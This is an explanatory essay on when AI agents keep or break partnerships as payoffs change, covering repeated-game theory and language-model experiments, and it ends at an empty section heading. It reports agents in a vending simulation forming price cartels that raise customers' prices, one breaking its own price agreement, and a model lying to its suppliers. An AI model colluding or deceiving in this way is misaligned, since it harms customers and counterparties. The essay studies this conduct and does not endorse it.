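# Whether AI agents keep their partnerships when the payoffs change

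## Partnerships between AI agents and the ways their incentives can change

AI agents that trade, negotiate or share work can form partnerships with one another, but a partnership that once suited both sides may later benefit one of them less than leaving would. In 2026, Andon Labs, an AI safety testing company, had three language models run competing vending machines on a simulated San Francisco street. Inc. Russia reported that one of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, proposed that nobody sell drinks below $2.15 a bottle, then cut its own price to $2.14 as soon as the other two agreed.

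Sol undercut its rivals without needing any change in the market. The agreement itself made undercutting more attractive, because a one-cent cut wins the most customers when all the rivals hold the same higher price. Most of the cases that follow have the same structure. A partnership means two or more agents that keep cooperating although each could gain at once by stopping. An alliance is a partnership against somebody else. Defection is an action that benefits an agent at its partner's expense, whether or not it breaks a promise.

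### How a language model plays a game

A language model takes in text and produces text. It becomes an agent when software lets it choose actions over many steps and keeps a memory of what happened. The agent receives the rules of a game, the payoffs and the history of play as text, and returns a move, often with its reasons.

In *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025) used a very simple set-up. They told the model in a prompt that it was playing a repeated game against an opponent, and they listed the reward for each combination of moves. In each round, the model was given the moves from all earlier rounds and chose whether to cooperate or defect. The wording of a prompt can bias the results, and they point out that including the sentence "Defecting is a great strategy in this game" would probably yield heavily biased data.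 They therefore tried several prompts in a pilot and kept the one that gave the most consistent play. They also repeated every pairing twenty times, partly because a model may answer the same text differently each time.

Other experiments are much more like a job. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the simulation behind the opening scene, an agent starts with $500 and one vending machine and has a simulated year to make money. It finds suppliers, bargains with them by email, moves stock and sets prices. A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. Andon Labs tells the agent at the start that only its bank balance at the end of the year counts. In the Arena version, several agents run machines at the same location. They may collaborate and trade, but Andon Labs scores each agent individually. The three models in the opening scene wrote to each other under pseudonyms, according to Vending Times'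 *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026).

In both kinds of experiment, a payoff of 5 is just a number in a prompt, and an agent's "self-interest" is the score it is instructed to raise. Experimenters can therefore change the incentives by editing a line of text. However, this setup doesn't establish how much weight a particular model gives the number, which matters a good deal for questions about its motives.

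### The prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists use the prisoner's dilemma to describe a partnership that each side is tempted to betray. Two players choose at the same time, without consulting each other, whether to cooperate or defect. Each player then receives one of four payoffs: T (temptation) for defecting on a cooperator, R (reward) for mutual cooperation, P (punishment) for mutual defection, or S (the sucker's payoff) for cooperating with a defector. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S.

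The price agreement fits this pattern. Inc. Russia gives the wholesale cost of a bottle as $1.50, so the agreed price left a margin of 65 cents. Suppose, for illustration, that there are only two machines, that they sell sixty bottles a day between them, and that buyers always go to the cheaper one. One seller's daily profit is then:

| | Rival charges $2.15 | Rival charges $2.14 |
|---|---|---|
| Charge $2.15 (cooperate) | R = $19.50 | S = $0 |
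| Charge $2.14 (defect) | T = $38.40 | P = $19.20 |

Charging $2.14 earns more whatever the rival does. The table also shows that the first cut costs only 30 cents a day if the rival matches it. Most of the loss comes later, because the same reasoning applies again at $2.13, $2.12, and so on down towards $1.50.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defection strictly dominates cooperation, meaning that it gives a player a higher payoff whatever the other player does. Mutual defection is therefore the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which no player can gain by changing its own strategy alone. Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of arrangements that help agents cooperate, uses payoffs of 3 for defecting against a cooperator (T), 2 for mutual cooperation (R), 1 for mutual defection (P) and 0 for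 cooperating against a defector (S). With these numbers, cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by one and raises its partner's by two. The researchers tested six recent models, all of which defected when they played such games only once.

### Repetition, groups and promises

Partners usually meet more than once. In the repeated (or iterated) prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play many rounds and see each other's past moves. A strategy is then a rule that gives the probability of cooperating next after every possible history. Theorists usually add a second condition on the payoffs, 2R > T + S, which ensures that steady cooperation gives the players a higher average payoff than taking turns exploiting each other.

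The length of the game matters as much as the payoffs. An experimenter can announce a fixed number of rounds, or can have each round followed by another with probability δ, called the continuation probability. Singh and colleagues used both designs. One version ran for exactly fifty rounds, and the other had a 0.05 probability of stopping after each round (δ = 0.95), so a game lasted twenty rounds on average. According to Tewolde and colleagues, not knowing when the repetition will end is crucial for cooperation between rational players.

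Two strategies recur in the literature. Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. It did particularly well in the political scientist Robert Axelrod's computer tournaments around 1980. Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects in every later round.

Singh and colleagues reuse the payoffs of Axelrod's tournament: T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0. With these payoffs, a player that defects once against tit-for-tat and then returns to cooperating earns 5 and then 0, when cooperating in both rounds would have earned 6. Against grim trigger, it earns 5 once and at most 1 in every later round, instead of 3 per round. Both strategies are conditional cooperators, meaning that they cooperate as long as the partner does, but after a single mistaken defection tit-for-tat resumes cooperating once the partner does, while grim trigger defects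 in every remaining round. Repeating the game with strategies like these can add equilibria in which both players cooperate, although defecting in every round remains an equilibrium.

The usual model for more than two players is the public goods game. Each player decides whether to contribute to a common pot, the pot grows, and everyone shares it equally, including those who contributed nothing. In the three-player version that Tewolde and colleagues use, the payoffs are as if each player started with one unit and the pot grew by half. If all three contribute, each ends with 1.5. If one keeps its unit, that player ends with 2 and the two contributors with 1 each. A lone contributor ends with 0.5 while the others have 1.5, and if nobody contributes, everyone keeps 1. A player gets back only half of the unit it contributes, so free-riding dominates, just as defection does between two players.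 But a player that punishes a free-rider by no longer contributing takes just as much from the partner who contributed, which is one reason cooperation is harder to sustain in groups than in pairs.

Language-model agents can also send each other messages, which players in the basic prisoner's dilemma cannot. Game theorists call messages "cheap talk" when they have no direct effect on payoffs and bind nobody. The $2.15 price floor was cheap talk because the agreement set no penalty for Sol when it charged $2.14. An agent breaks a commitment when it announces one action and takes another. This is narrower than defection, since an agent can defect without having promised anything. In the kind of contract that Tewolde and colleagues study, by contrast, the players change the payoffs by agreeing on payments between themselves that depend on what each of them does.

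### Six ways the incentives can change

An incentive shift is any change in payoffs, continuation probability or available partners that alters what an agent gains by staying or leaving. In each of the invented examples below, two vending-machine operators have agreed on a price floor and order their stock together.

| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A larger temptation | T rises | A hotel will buy 500 bottles today from whichever machine is cheaper. |
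| A smaller reward | R falls | The wholesaler halves the discount on joint orders. |
| A better outside option | Leaving altogether pays more | A second wholesaler offers one operator the full discount without a partner. |
| A shorter future | δ falls | The simulated year ends next week. |
| A new partner | The other player | A different model takes over the neighbouring machine and has no record of the agreement. |
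| A side offer from a third party | A payment tied to one move | A supplier promises a rebate to the operator that breaks the price floor. |

An outside option is easy to confuse with a side offer. An outside option gives the agent an alternative to the partnership, while a side offer pays it for a particular move within the partnership. That payment can reward either keeping or breaking an agreement, so the supplier could also pay the operators to keep their word.

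Each of these shifts can also make staying more attractive when it runs in the opposite direction, as when a game lasts longer than the players expected. A large enough shift changes the game itself. With the earlier payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if R drops from 3 to 0.5, mutual cooperation yields less than mutual defection, and an agent that leaves is abandoning an arrangement that no longer benefits either side. If T instead rises from 5 to 7, the condition 2R > T + S fails, and two players who take turns defecting average 3.5 a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. Someone who counted only cooperative moves would record a collapse in this second case, even though the two agents might be working together better than before.

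How an agent learns that its payoffs have changed depends on the experiment. In a matrix game, the prompt states the new payoffs. In a business simulation, the agent has to infer them from its sales and its mail, which is sometimes unreliable. Andon Labs included suppliers in *Vending-Bench 2* that quote unreasonable prices or try bait-and-switch tactics, and others that are trustworthy but may go out of business. An agent that stays in a partnership in this simulation after better terms appear may not have noticed them.

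### Whether agents cooperate, whether they continue, and why

People who discuss cooperation between AI agents often conflate three questions: whether the agents cooperate, whether they keep cooperating after their incentives change, and why they do.

Three agents that each play fifty rounds with a partner that never defects can all cooperate in every round for different reasons. The first cooperates unconditionally. The second plays tit-for-tat. The third calculates in each round whether cooperating or defecting would earn it more, and cooperates because it expects retaliation if it defects. If the gain from defecting rises enough to outweigh the expected retaliation, the third agent defects and the other two keep cooperating. If instead the partner defects, the tit-for-tat agent defects in return and the unconditional cooperator does not. Measuring the cooperation rate at fixed payoffs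 with a partner that always cooperates would not distinguish the three agents, however many rounds they played.

An opportunistic cooperator cooperates only while it gains more from cooperating than from defecting. A principled cooperator keeps cooperating even when it would gain more by defecting, within limits it could state in advance. The definition includes limits because nobody would want an agent that stays with a cheating partner forever. A principled agent can therefore cooperate conditionally, for example by keeping to an agreement until its partner breaks it.

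If an agent still cooperates after the payoffs change, that does not show why. Suppose an experimenter raises T, the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, from 5 to 7, and the agent cooperates as before. It may be following a rule, it may expect a punishment that would take away more than the extra two points, or it may have overlooked one altered number in a long prompt. Only the first would make it a principled cooperator. Further changes would distinguish these explanations. For example, if the experimenter removed the chance of punishment, an agent that cooperated because of it should stop.

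An agent's motive for cooperating may not matter for some purposes. Tewolde and colleagues call their approach "morality-agnostic" because they look for arrangements under which even a purely selfish agent would choose to cooperate. That might satisfy an operator who controls the arrangement and can rely on it to last. The motive matters more when the payoffs change in a way nobody planned for, because an agent that stayed only for the payoff then has no reason to stay.

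### Partnerships that harm outsiders

The payoffs T, R, P and S in the table above cover only the players. They leave out the vending machines' customers, who pay the entire agreed margin. Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits* describes an earlier run of the same simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, coordinated prices with its rivals and the price of bottled water rose to $3. Customers are worse off when a partnership of that kind holds than when it breaks, so Sol's defection at $2.14 helped them slightly.

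Calling an agent's behavior "cooperation" or "defection" does not settle whether it was right. Sometimes an agent should decline to form a partnership at all. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. Its successor, Opus 5.5, considered collusion and rejected it about thirty times, although it continued to lie to its suppliers. If the two were judged only by their cooperation with other sellers, Opus 5.5 would look like the worse partner.

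## When a partnership survives a change in payoffs: the theory

Game theorists have derived inequalities that show when an agent that cooperates only out of self-interest does better by staying in a partnership than by leaving. Researchers can use them to calculate in advance which changes in payoffs a partnership between such agents can survive, then compare the predictions with how agents behave in experiments. An agent that leaves when staying would have given it a higher payoff has either miscalculated or expects its partner to leave.

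### The grim-trigger condition

Suppose both partners play grim trigger, so that one defection ends their cooperation for good. An agent that cooperates gets R in this round and R in every later round that takes place. The next round takes place with probability δ, the one after it with probability δ², and so on, which makes the expected total

R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

An agent that defects gets T now. Its partner then defects in every later round, and the best reply to that is to defect as well, for P each time:

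T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

Cooperating is at least as good when R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δP / (1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by (1 − δ) gives R ≥ (1 − δ)T + δP, and moving the terms with δ to one side gives δ(T − P) ≥ T − R. Hence

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

The right-hand side is the cooperation threshold. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016), in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, point out that grim trigger is the strongest possible punishment for a defection. So if δ is below this threshold, no milder threat will make steady cooperation worthwhile either.

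Take two vending-machine operators with a price agreement, and let T = 8, R = 6, P = 2 and S = 0. Each round has a 0.6 probability of leading to another, so the partnership lasts two and a half rounds on average. The threshold is (8 − 6) / (8 − 2), or one third, and the agreement holds comfortably. Three shifts then have quite different effects:

| Incentive shift | Value of cooperating throughout | Value of defecting now | Threshold | Partnership |
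|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 11 | 0.33 | Holds |
| P rises from 2 to 5 | 15 | 15.5 | 0.67 | Breaks |
| δ falls from 0.6 to 0.3 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 0.33 | Breaks |
| T rises from 8 to 11 | 15 | 14 | 0.56 | Holds |

Adding three points to P breaks the partnership, but adding three to T does not, because a defector collects T once and P in every round afterwards. At δ = 0.6, each point added to T raises the value of defecting by 1 and each point added to P raises it by 1.5, while each point taken off R lowers the value of cooperating by 2.5. Cooperating is initially worth 4 more than defecting, so the partnership breaks once T rises above 12, P rises above about 4.7, or R falls below 4.4. An outside option works like a higher P. If an operator can leave and earn 5 a round with another wholesaler, its partner's threat to hold it to 2 a round does little to deter it from defecting.

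The threshold also depends on how the partner punishes. Against tit-for-tat in the original example, a player who defects once and then returns to cooperation gains 2 points immediately but loses an expected δ(R − S) = 3.6 points in the next round, so defecting isn't worthwhile. With T at 11, the gain rises to 5 points while the expected loss stays at 3.6. The partnership therefore breaks at this larger temptation if the partners forgive after one round, even though it would survive if they never forgave.

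### When cooperation is the safer bet

The grim-trigger condition does not include the sucker's payoff, S, because the derivation assumes that the agent is sure its partner is cooperating. That certainty is hard to justify after an incentive shift, because the partner has also seen the new payoffs and may be about to defect.

Blonski, Ockenfels and Spagnolo (2011), in *Equilibrium Selection in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, derived a stricter critical value of δ from a set of axioms about which equilibrium players should select. Blonski and Spagnolo (2015), in *Prisoners’ other Dilemma*, reached the same value by measuring how risky cooperation is next to the one entirely safe equilibrium, in which both players always defect. The calculation is short. Imagine an agent that thinks its partner equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect in every round. It has the same two strategies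 to choose from:

| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Play grim trigger | R / (1 − δ) | S + δP / (1 − δ) |
| Always defect | T + δP / (1 − δ) | P / (1 − δ) |

With even odds, grim trigger is at least as good when the sum of its row is at least the sum of the other. The term δP / (1 − δ) appears in both sums and cancels, which leaves (R − P) / (1 − δ) ≥ T − S, or

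δ ≥ 1 − (R − P) / (T − S)

Game theorists then call cooperation risk-dominant, meaning it is the better choice for an agent that has no idea which of the two strategies its partner will follow. In the example, the critical value is 1 − 4/8 = 0.50, and δ = 0.6 is above it. When T rises to 11, the critical value rises to 1 − 4/11 = 0.64. Cooperation is still an equilibrium at δ = 0.6, since an agent that expects its partner to cooperate loses by defecting, but it is no longer risk-dominant.

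The change in payoffs raises the level of trust an agent needs to cooperate. In the original example, grim trigger earns 15 against a cooperative partner and 3 against one that always defects, while always defecting earns 11 and 5 against the same partners. Grim trigger is therefore the better choice if the agent thinks the chance of a cooperative partner is above one third. With T at 11, always defecting earns 14 and 5, and the required chance rises to two thirds. An agent that put the chance at 50 percent should have cooperated before the shift and should defect after it, even though the partnership passes the first test in both cases.

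### How well the conditions predict human cooperation

Dal Bó and Fréchette pooled data from fifteen papers in which people played prisoner's dilemmas for money. The data cover 2,415 participants, 32 combinations of payoffs and δ, and 157,170 choices. Participants played several separate repeated games under the same conditions, which let them learn. The table gives the percentage who cooperated in the first round of a game.

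| | First game | Seventh game | Fifteenth game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation is an equilibrium | 51 | 49 | 53 |
| Cooperation is not an equilibrium | 34 | 14 | 17 |
| Cooperation is risk-dominant | 54 | 56 | 63 |
| Cooperation is not risk-dominant | 36 | 16 | 20 |

Both conditions predict when cooperation will fail much better than when it will succeed. Where cooperation is not an equilibrium, people start out cooperating a third of the time and mostly stop once they have some experience. Dal Bó and Fréchette had seen the same decline in their own laboratory, as they reported in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. Where cooperation is an equilibrium, only about half cooperate on average, and the rate varies enormously. In one experiment with δ = 0.875 and a small temptation, 86 percent cooperated in the first round of the seventh game. In another with δ = 0.75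 and a very heavy loss for the player who cooperates alone, hardly anyone did, although cooperation was an equilibrium there too.

Games that pass the first test but fail the second matter most for incentive shifts, because a moderate rise in temptation moves a partnership into this group. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that people cooperate in these games about as rarely as in one-shot games. Even when a game passes the second test, cooperation is high only if the required level of trust is very low. Judging by this human evidence, the partnership in the example with T at 11 is much less secure than its grim-trigger threshold suggests.

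After rescaling, the running example matches a game that Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan used in the first experiment of this kind, in 1978. For that game, the survey estimates that people in their fifteenth game cooperate in the first round 20 percent of the time when δ is 0.105, 50 percent when it is 0.5 and 81 percent when it is 0.895. In their first game, the estimates are 49, 55 and 62 percent, so people who have not played before respond only weakly to how long the game is likely to last. A language model that plays a single game with no record of earlier ones is in a loosely similar position. The comparison is loose because the model's training data may include a good deal about the prisoner's dilemma.

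All these figures compare people who faced different payoffs from the start. The survey describes an experiment by Fréchette and Yuksel, with δ = 0.75, in which the payoffs changed for the same people. After the change, the players could no longer sustain joint cooperation in equilibrium, though they could still have taken turns. Cooperation fell quickly and by a large amount, with little sign of turn-taking.

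People also punish roughly as the theory assumes. In fifteen of the seventeen experimental conditions for which researchers worked out participants' strategies, always defecting, grim trigger and tit-for-tat together made up the majority. Unconditional cooperation was rare.

Unlike most of these participants, language-model agents can often talk before they play. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, argues that communication calls for a different critical value of δ from either of those above, and found that this value helped predict cooperation in the laboratory. The two earlier thresholds should therefore not be treated as exact for agents that exchange messages.

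δ can affect a language model's choices only if the model looks beyond the current round. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, studies agents that infer a partner's strategy from the history of play and then choose a plan for the rest of the game. Kang proves that such agents eventually come close to a Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, provided that the partner's actual strategy is among those they consider. Agents that only predict the partner's next move and respond to it are guaranteed no more than an equilibrium of the single round, which in the prisoner's dilemma is mutual defection. Raising δ from 0.3 to 0.9 doesn't change how these agents play. The theorem also doesn't determine which equilibrium the agents that plan ahead will reach, and they could end up always defecting.

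### Temptations that last one round

Many real temptations are brief. A hotel wants 500 bottles today and will not be back tomorrow. If the offer raises the payoff for defecting in this round only, the agent weighs what it gains now, T − R at today's prices, against what it loses when its partner stops cooperating. From the next round on it would get P instead of R, an expected loss of

δ(R − P) / (1 − δ) = 0.6 × 4 / 0.4 = 6

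A one-round offer therefore breaks the example's partnership if it raises T above 12 for the day, which is more than 6 points above R. The limit is the same for a permanent rise in T, because under grim trigger a defector can exploit a cooperating partner only once.

For the other payoffs, how long the change lasts matters a lot. A permanent fall in R breaks the partnership if R drops below 4.4. If R falls for a single round and then recovers, the partnership breaks only if R drops below 2, because the agent still has 6 points of future cooperation to protect and would gain 8 − R by defecting. Below 2, mutual cooperation yields less than mutual defection anyway.

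Advance notice of a shift can do more harm than the shift itself. Suppose both operators know that P will be 5 from round 10 onwards, which puts the threshold above their δ of 0.6. Both will defect from round 10 on. Neither then loses anything by defecting in round 9, since the partner will defect in round 10 regardless, so both defect in round 9 too. This removes any reason to cooperate in round 8, and the same argument runs back to round 1. The payoffs in the first nine rounds would easily have supported cooperation if the operators had not known about the change. Game theorists call this unravelling, or backward induction, and a game with an announced final round unravels for the same reason.

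A breakdown at an unknown date does far less harm than one at a known date. Suppose the breakdown happens without warning, with probability q after each round. Future cooperation then has value only if the game continues and the breakdown has not happened, so δ(1 − q) replaces δ in the threshold formula. The condition becomes 0.6(1 − q) ≥ 1/3, which holds for any q up to 4/9. The two operators could therefore face a 40 percent chance of breakdown after every round and still do best to cooperate until it happens.

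Unravelling also requires each partner to be certain of the date, certain that the other knows it, certain that the other knows that it knows, and so on. Abraham Neyman's *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma* shows that a very small departure from this shared certainty about the number of rounds is enough to make cooperation possible again. Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* reports that people in laboratory games cooperated significantly more when the end was random than when the number of rounds was fixed. Even with a fixed end, people tend to cooperate for a while and stop near the end, rather than defect from the first round as the unravelling argument predicts.

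### Agreeing to excuse some defections

Even a one-round temptation can unravel a partnership if it is announced in advance. If both operators know that T will be 13 in round 10 only, both will defect in that round. If they treat this as a betrayal and never cooperate again, round 10 is in effect the end of the partnership, so they have no reason to cooperate in round 9 or, by the same reasoning, in any earlier round.

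They can avoid this by agreeing beforehand that defection in round 10 does not count. Both defect in that round, collect 2 points each, and resume cooperating in round 11. An agent that defects early, in round 9, then gains 2 points but forfeits the cooperation from round 11 on. Round 11 takes place with probability 0.6² = 0.36, so the expected loss is 0.36 × 4 / 0.4 = 3.6 points. This is more than the 2 points gained, so the agent does better by cooperating in round 9.

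In *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, Rotemberg and Saloner (1986) modeled partnerships in which the temptation to cheat varies at random. A few firms keep prices high without a binding contract while demand fluctuates. In each period, all the firms see how strong demand is and then set their prices. A firm that undercuts the rest takes the whole market, so its gain grows with current demand. Its punishment is the loss of future profits, which depend on average demand and are therefore the same whatever current demand is. Above some level of demand, a firm gains more by undercutting than it loses from the punishment.

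The best response Rotemberg and Saloner found is to cooperate less fully when demand is high. In the opening example, sixty bottles a day at a margin of 65 cents gave each of two sellers $19.50, and undercutting by a cent roughly doubled that. Suppose a seller would lose $30 of future profit if the agreement collapsed. The agreement holds on an ordinary day but breaks when buyers want 120 bottles, because undercutting then gains about $39. If the sellers lower the floor to $2.00 for that day, each earns $30 by keeping to it and can gain no more than another $30 by cheating, so the agreement holds. Prices therefore fall when demand is strongest, contrary to the common belief that price wars break out in recessions. Rotemberg and Saloner found this consistent with American railroads in the 1880s, the car industry in the 1950s and the price of cement.

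Their working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), also considers firms that can choose only between the full monopoly price and the competitive one. These firms expect competition whenever demand is high, and that expectation is enough to cause it. When demand drops, they cooperate again without any firm having punished another. This is the case of the excused defection, and it applies directly to the running example.

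Suppose a random fraction q of rounds are high-temptation rounds, with T above 12, and both operators can see which kind of round they are in before they choose. They agree to defect in those rounds and cooperate in the others. In an average future round, the agreement is then worth only (1 − q)(R − P) more than permanent defection. An agent that cheats in an ordinary round gains T − R = 2 and loses δ(1 − q)(R − P) / (1 − δ) = 6(1 − q). It does at least as well by keeping the agreement when 6(1 − q) ≥ 2, which means high-temptation rounds make up at most two thirds of the total.

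Without the excuse clause, the first round with a strong temptation would end the partnership. That would be a breakdown at an unknown date, so the limit would be the 4/9 calculated earlier. The excuse clause therefore makes the partnership last longer and lets it withstand more frequent temptations.

However, excusing a third of the rounds reduces the loss that deters cheating from 6 points to 4. The partnership would previously have survived a one-round gain of 5, but now that gain is enough to break it, so the partners have to excuse those rounds as well. Rotemberg and Saloner noticed the same effect in their model, where firms limited to two prices earn less, which weakens the punishment and leaves fewer levels of demand at which they can cooperate. The arrangement also relies on both partners seeing the temptation. If a supplier privately offers one operator a rebate for breaking the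 price floor, the other operator sees only a defection and cannot tell whether the agreement excuses it.

When an observer of such a partnership sees a defection in a high-temptation round followed by renewed cooperation, the two agents may be doing what they agreed to do.

### A small chance that the partner is committed

Excusing a round does not help when the end is final. Yet people cooperate in games with a known last round, and Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, set out to explain how selfish and rational players could do so. In their game, the number of rounds is fixed and the players add up their payoffs. Their explanation depends on one player, B, thinking there is a small probability ε that the other, A, can only play tit-for-tat, though A is most likely as selfish as B.

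A committed tit-for-tat player never defects first, so if A does, both players know for certain that A is selfish. Both then defect in every remaining round, earning P each time. As long as A behaves like a tit-for-tat player, B cannot rule out that A is one.

B has good reason to keep cooperating. Suppose B cooperates until A first defects and then defects in every later round. If A is selfish, B gets the sucker's payoff at most once, which in the running example is 2 points less than mutual defection. If A is committed, B gains 4 points in every remaining round. With ε at 10 percent and fifty rounds to go, the plan's expected payoff is at least 0.1 × 50 × 4 − 2 = 18 points higher than that of mutual defection throughout. A selfish A can work this out too, and it imitates a committed player because its reputation is worth more than the extra points from one defection.

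Kreps and colleagues calculate how long this must last. They rescale the payoffs so that mutual defection gives 0, mutual cooperation gives 1, defecting on a cooperator gives *a*, and cooperating with a defector gives *b*, which is negative. A selfish A plays tit-for-tat with certainty as long as more than (2*a* − 4*b* + 2ε) / ε rounds remain. In the running example, *a* is 1.5 and *b* is −0.5. If ε is 10 percent, the threshold is 52 rounds, so in a game of 1,000 rounds a selfish A plays tit-for-tat for at least the first 948. If ε is 1 percent, the threshold rises to 502 rounds.

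The number of rounds in which anyone defects has an upper limit that depends on ε and the payoffs, not on the length of the game. In a long enough game, defection is confined to a small part at the end, unless both players are stuck in an equilibrium worse for them than another available one. Kreps and colleagues call their limits loose and mention a case in which defection should appear only in the last round. Andreoni and Miller tested the model directly on people in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* and found that it predicted their play well.

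The kind of doubt matters more than its size. Kreps and colleagues replaced the committed player with one that merely enjoys cooperating with a cooperative partner, and so gets a lower payoff from defecting against such a partner than from cooperating. If the doubt concerns only one of the players, both defect in every round. If each player has this doubt about the other, cooperation becomes possible but not guaranteed. Suspecting that a partner follows a rule from round to round therefore does more for cooperation than suspecting that it enjoys cooperating.

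In another variant, B knows that A is selfish, but A is not sure that B knows. A keeps up the imitation in the hope of fooling B, and B pretends to be fooled because doing so benefits B too.

A few principled agents could thus keep a whole population of opportunistic ones cooperating, as long as nobody can tell them apart. The same result implies that experimenters will have difficulty distinguishing the two by their behavior, because an opportunistic agent makes the same moves as a principled one for most of a long game.

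### Games in which the players' actions change the payoffs

So far, the payoffs have changed for reasons outside the partnership. In a stochastic game, the players' own moves determine which payoffs they face next. For instance, two operators who share a cold store both do worse the week after one of them neglects it.

*Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a game of this kind for simple reinforcement-learning agents, which learn by trial and error and are not language models. Each agent estimates how much each action is worth in each situation, usually picks the action with the highest estimate, and occasionally picks one at random. Cooperating costs an agent c and gives its partner a benefit, which is b_A when the environment is in a productive state and a smaller b_B when it is degraded. Any defection leads to the degraded state in the next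 round, while mutual cooperation preserves or restores the productive state. The agents observe the state but not each other's past actions.

Two cooperative outcomes are stable under learning if the agents care enough about the future, which a discount factor γ measures in the way δ does above. In the first, agents cooperate in the productive state and defect in the degraded one. One defection then condemns both to the degraded state for good, so the outcome works like grim trigger, and its condition, γ > c/b_A, is the grim-trigger threshold in different letters. In the second, agents cooperate in both states. Someone who defects saves c now, suffers the degraded state for one round, and sees the productive state return after that. Defection fails to pay when γ(b_A − b_B) is greater than c, or

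γ > c / (b_A − b_B)

This second outcome is unconditional cooperation between selfish agents. Direct retaliation cannot support it, because an agent that always cooperates never retaliates, so its partner can exploit it. Here the environment penalizes defection instead. Unconditional cooperation also survives accidents better, since a stray defection leads to one bad round instead of ending the partnership. In simulations that began with everyone defecting, with b_A = 5, b_B = 2 and c = 1, the agents consistently learned to cooperate in both states. The simulations used a γ of 0.999, far above the two thresholds of 0.2 and 0.33, so the evidence for where the thresholds lie is the mathematical proof. When Geng and colleagues studied a related game in groups, unconditional cooperation became harder to sustain as the groups grew.

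Learning agents also differ from people in the ordinary repeated game. Geng and colleagues find that tit-for-tat is not a stable outcome of learning in this game, and that grim trigger becomes unstable when agents are very patient and rarely experiment. The agents settle on "win-stay, lose-shift", which cooperates after both players made the same move and defects after they made different ones. Dal Bó and Fréchette found at most a small share of people using this strategy. Human experiments may therefore be a poor guide to how a trained agent retaliates, even when the payoffs and thresholds are the same.

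The running example fits this framework, with c = 2, a benefit of 6, and an extra 2 points a round for everybody. Suppose that a defection lowers the benefit to 2.5 for the next round. With a weight of 0.6 on the future, a defector gains 2 points and loses 0.6 × 3.5 = 2.1, so unconditional cooperation holds. If the benefit in this degraded state then rises to 3, the loss shrinks to 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 and cooperation no longer holds, although no payoff has gone down.

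## How agents behave when the future of the partnership shortens

An experimenter can shorten a partnership's expected future without changing the payoffs by raising the chance that each round is the last. In such experiments, some language models have started defecting at roughly the point where the cooperation threshold predicts a self-interested agent would. Others kept cooperating even when another round was very unlikely, and it is harder to establish why.

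### Three chances of ending

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of the repeated prisoner's dilemma with Axelrod's payoffs (T = 5, R = 3, P = 1, S = 0). In most of them, two language models competed with ten fixed strategies, such as tit-for-tat, grim trigger and one that moves at random. Each tournament had five phases. In each phase, every player met every other, and then copies of strategies that scored well per move replaced copies of those that scored badly. Before each move, the model received a prompt with the payoffs, the history of the match, the chance that the match would end after the round, and an instruction to maximize its total score. The model wrote a short rationale and then chose its move.

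The threshold for these payoffs is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. The table shows the value of each course of action against a grim-trigger partner, and the share of moves on which Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini cooperated.

| Chance of ending | δ | Value of cooperating throughout | Value of defecting now | Gemini | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 30 | 14 | 85.2% | 87.6% |
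| 25% | 0.75 | 12 | 8 | 76.8% | 87.1% |
| 75% | 0.25 | 4 | 5.3 | 2.2% | 95.7% |

In the first two settings, cooperation can be an equilibrium and is also risk-dominant, since the stricter critical value is 0.6. In the third, no threat of punishment is strong enough to sustain cooperation. In theory, cooperation should therefore break down between the second setting and the third, which is where Gemini's collapsed.

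Gemini had already become less forgiving by the second setting. After a partner exploited it, it cooperated in the next round 3.4 percent of the time in the first setting and 1.7 percent in the second. After it exploited a partner, that rate fell from 20.2 to 12.8 percent. In the third setting, it defected whatever had happened in the previous round, so its few cooperative moves must all have been opening moves.

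GPT-4o mini instead became more willing to return to cooperation. Between the first two settings, its rate of doing so rose from 15.5 to 18.5 percent after a partner had exploited it, and from 33 to 56 percent after it had exploited a partner. Payne and Alloui-Cros describe its play in the third setting as pure, unconditional cooperation, but their own figures better fit a conditional cooperator that punished defectors and rarely, if ever, defected first. The model retaliated five times in 194 moves and cooperated one time in six after being exploited, which implies that it had six chances to retaliate and took five. It was eliminated from the tournament as a result, with no copies left after two phases, while Gemini grew from two copies to sixteen.

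The models were small and their makers have since replaced them, and Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once. The 30-round cap matters less, because a match had under a 5 percent chance of reaching it even in the longest setting. A bigger problem for the question here is that no partnership's expected future shortened during a match. The chance of ending after each round stayed the same throughout, and the models carried no memory from one match to the next, so the results only compare partnerships that began with different expected lengths.

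### Random endings and announced endings

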